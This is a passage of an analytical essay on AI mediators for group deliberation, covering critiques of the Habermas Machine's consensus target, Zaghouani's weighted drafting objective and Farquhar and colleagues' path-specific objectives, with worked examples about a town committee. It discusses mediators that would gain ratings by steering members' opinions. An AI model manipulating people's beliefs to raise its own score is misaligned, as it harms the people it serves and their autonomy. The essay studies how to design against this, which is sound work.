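Members' approval seems a better target because they decide whether the mediator has done well, but it favours conclusions that are easier to approve of. The Habermas Machine uses this target when it selects the statements it predicts members will rank highly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that with very large groups, the system might produce short, bland statements with little content.

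Critics also object to consensus as an aim. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that using a machine to generate consensus raises problems about what kind of agreement results, how morally inclusive it is, and what idea of rationality lies behind it. These problems concern people's practical autonomy (their ability to govern their own actions) as well as theory.

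*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as a necessary result. Its process cannot end with members recognising that their positions are irreconcilable, because a run without an agreed statement would count as a failure. Palomo Hernández thinks this misreads Habermas, who holds that people who deliberate must be open to agreement instead of merely trying to impose their own position. They need not reach agreement, and Habermas has called consensus "unattainable". Habermas also holds that conclusions must stay open to challenge, which may be harder once a machine has presented one as the group's own.

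In *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that friction helps people understand each other's values. A machine might find wording that everybody accepts without addressing the underlying dispute. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less closely if they think its author is neutral. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices, such as how the system ranks statements.

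Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such a statement records a settled disagreement and gives the group an agenda for a vote or negotiation. They add that the machine only makes proposals, which members can criticise, revise or reject.

This answers part of the objection, because the machine could write, "We all want the youth club to stay open, but we are divided between roads and the library." But it would select that statement only if it predicted that members would rank it above the alternatives, and more of them might prefer "We support balanced investment in our town," which leaves out the disagreement.

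A supplier could instead ask members whether the statement describes their position correctly, much as in Stray's equal-approval test, and reward the mediator for accuracy. A divided committee could then give the mediator as high a score as a united one. Positions that are easy to describe would still have an advantage.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that every draft include a line naming the conflicts that remain. The mediator would choose the draft with the highest value of

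α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main clusters of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority ones, and erasure measures how much important criticism it omits. Ignoring coverage and erasure, suppose a compromise scores 0.8 for endorsement and 0.4 for diversity, while a statement that records the split scores 0.6 and 0.9. If endorsement's weight, α, is 0.8 and diversity's weight, γ, is 0.2, the compromise scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If both weights are 0.5, the statement recording the split scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60.

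Zaghouani accepts that the weights "encode normative assumptions" and suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights before the deliberation starts. The proposal is a design that still needs testing. The mediator would still have several goals, but the members could see them and argue about them.

### Ignoring effects on opinions

A subtler approach lets the mediator pursue ratings or approval but gives it no credit for gains that come from changing members' opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed this approach for AI systems in general in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily say what state it should be in and a system could easily do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Political beliefs are one of their examples.

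The method starts from a diagram of causes and effects. For a mediator, two of the routes from a message to its score are:

- message → how the discussion runs → members' rating
- message → members' opinions → members' rating

A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. The method therefore cuts the arrows that lead from the message to opinions, including the indirect ones that run through the discussion. It does this only in the calculation of the score, since the message still affects real opinions. The mediator's score becomes

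U(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the rating, a is the message under consideration, and ā is a default message. Z_ā stands for the opinions members would have held after the default message.

The supplier's committees rate their meetings 4.6 on average when they choose a three-way split and 4.1 otherwise. The supplier has three versions of its mediator. The current one is the default, the second mentions compromises earlier, and the third writes clearer summaries, which add 0.2 to every rating but happen to make the split less popular.

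| Version | Committees that choose the split | Actual average rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current mediator | 30% | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Earlier compromises | 50% | 4.35 | 4.25 |
| Clearer summaries | 10% | 4.35 | 4.45 |

The second version gets a better rating only because it changes decisions, so the path-specific score gives it no advantage. Unlike a reward for unchanged opinions, this score doesn't penalise the mediator when someone learns something and reconsiders, so it gives the mediator no reason to hide the club's accounts. But it favours the third version, which cuts support for the split as a side effect, so the mediator would still steer committees away from the split despite having no incentive to do so.

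Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

They tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had designed. The method slowed the drift in readers' interests without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. It did not stop the drift, which even random recommendations caused to some extent.

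Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves when influences pull in many directions. This is less reassuring for a mediator that serves thousands of committees, because its side effects may all push them the same way. In a study by Fisher and colleagues, for example, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in the same direction on two topics.

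The supplier must also choose the default and estimate what members would have thought under it. The simplest estimate is the opinions members report before the meeting, which works if the default would change them little. Otherwise, the supplier must predict how they would have changed. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot generally identify these effects when a system acts over several steps, as a mediator does. The supplier would need further assumptions or a simulation of the committee. If the estimate depended on the mediator's own messages, errors in those assumptions or the simulation could restore the incentive to steer without anyone noticing.

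### Which senses of "goal-free" are attainable

If "goal-free" means having no standard at all, only a facilitator that stays silent or follows a fixed script qualifies, and in the second case the script's author chooses the standard. An adaptive facilitator cannot be goal-free in this sense, because it needs a standard for judging which interventions are worth making.

A facilitator can be goal-free in the narrower sense that it favors no conclusion. Simple software that gives members equal turns and ends the discussion at a fixed time is goal-free in this sense, because it can follow its rules whatever the group concludes. A language model with neutral instructions may come close, but reading the instructions cannot confirm this, because training may have given the model preferences that nobody wrote down. The supplier also has to avoid choosing between versions by ratings that depend on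 what committees decide.

Path-specific objectives can in principle remove a facilitator's incentive to change opinions, although Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this only in simulations. None of these designs guarantees that a useful facilitator will leave every option's chances unchanged. A supplier can truthfully say that its mediator has no goal of getting the youth club its £25,000, but the club may still get the money because of the mediator.
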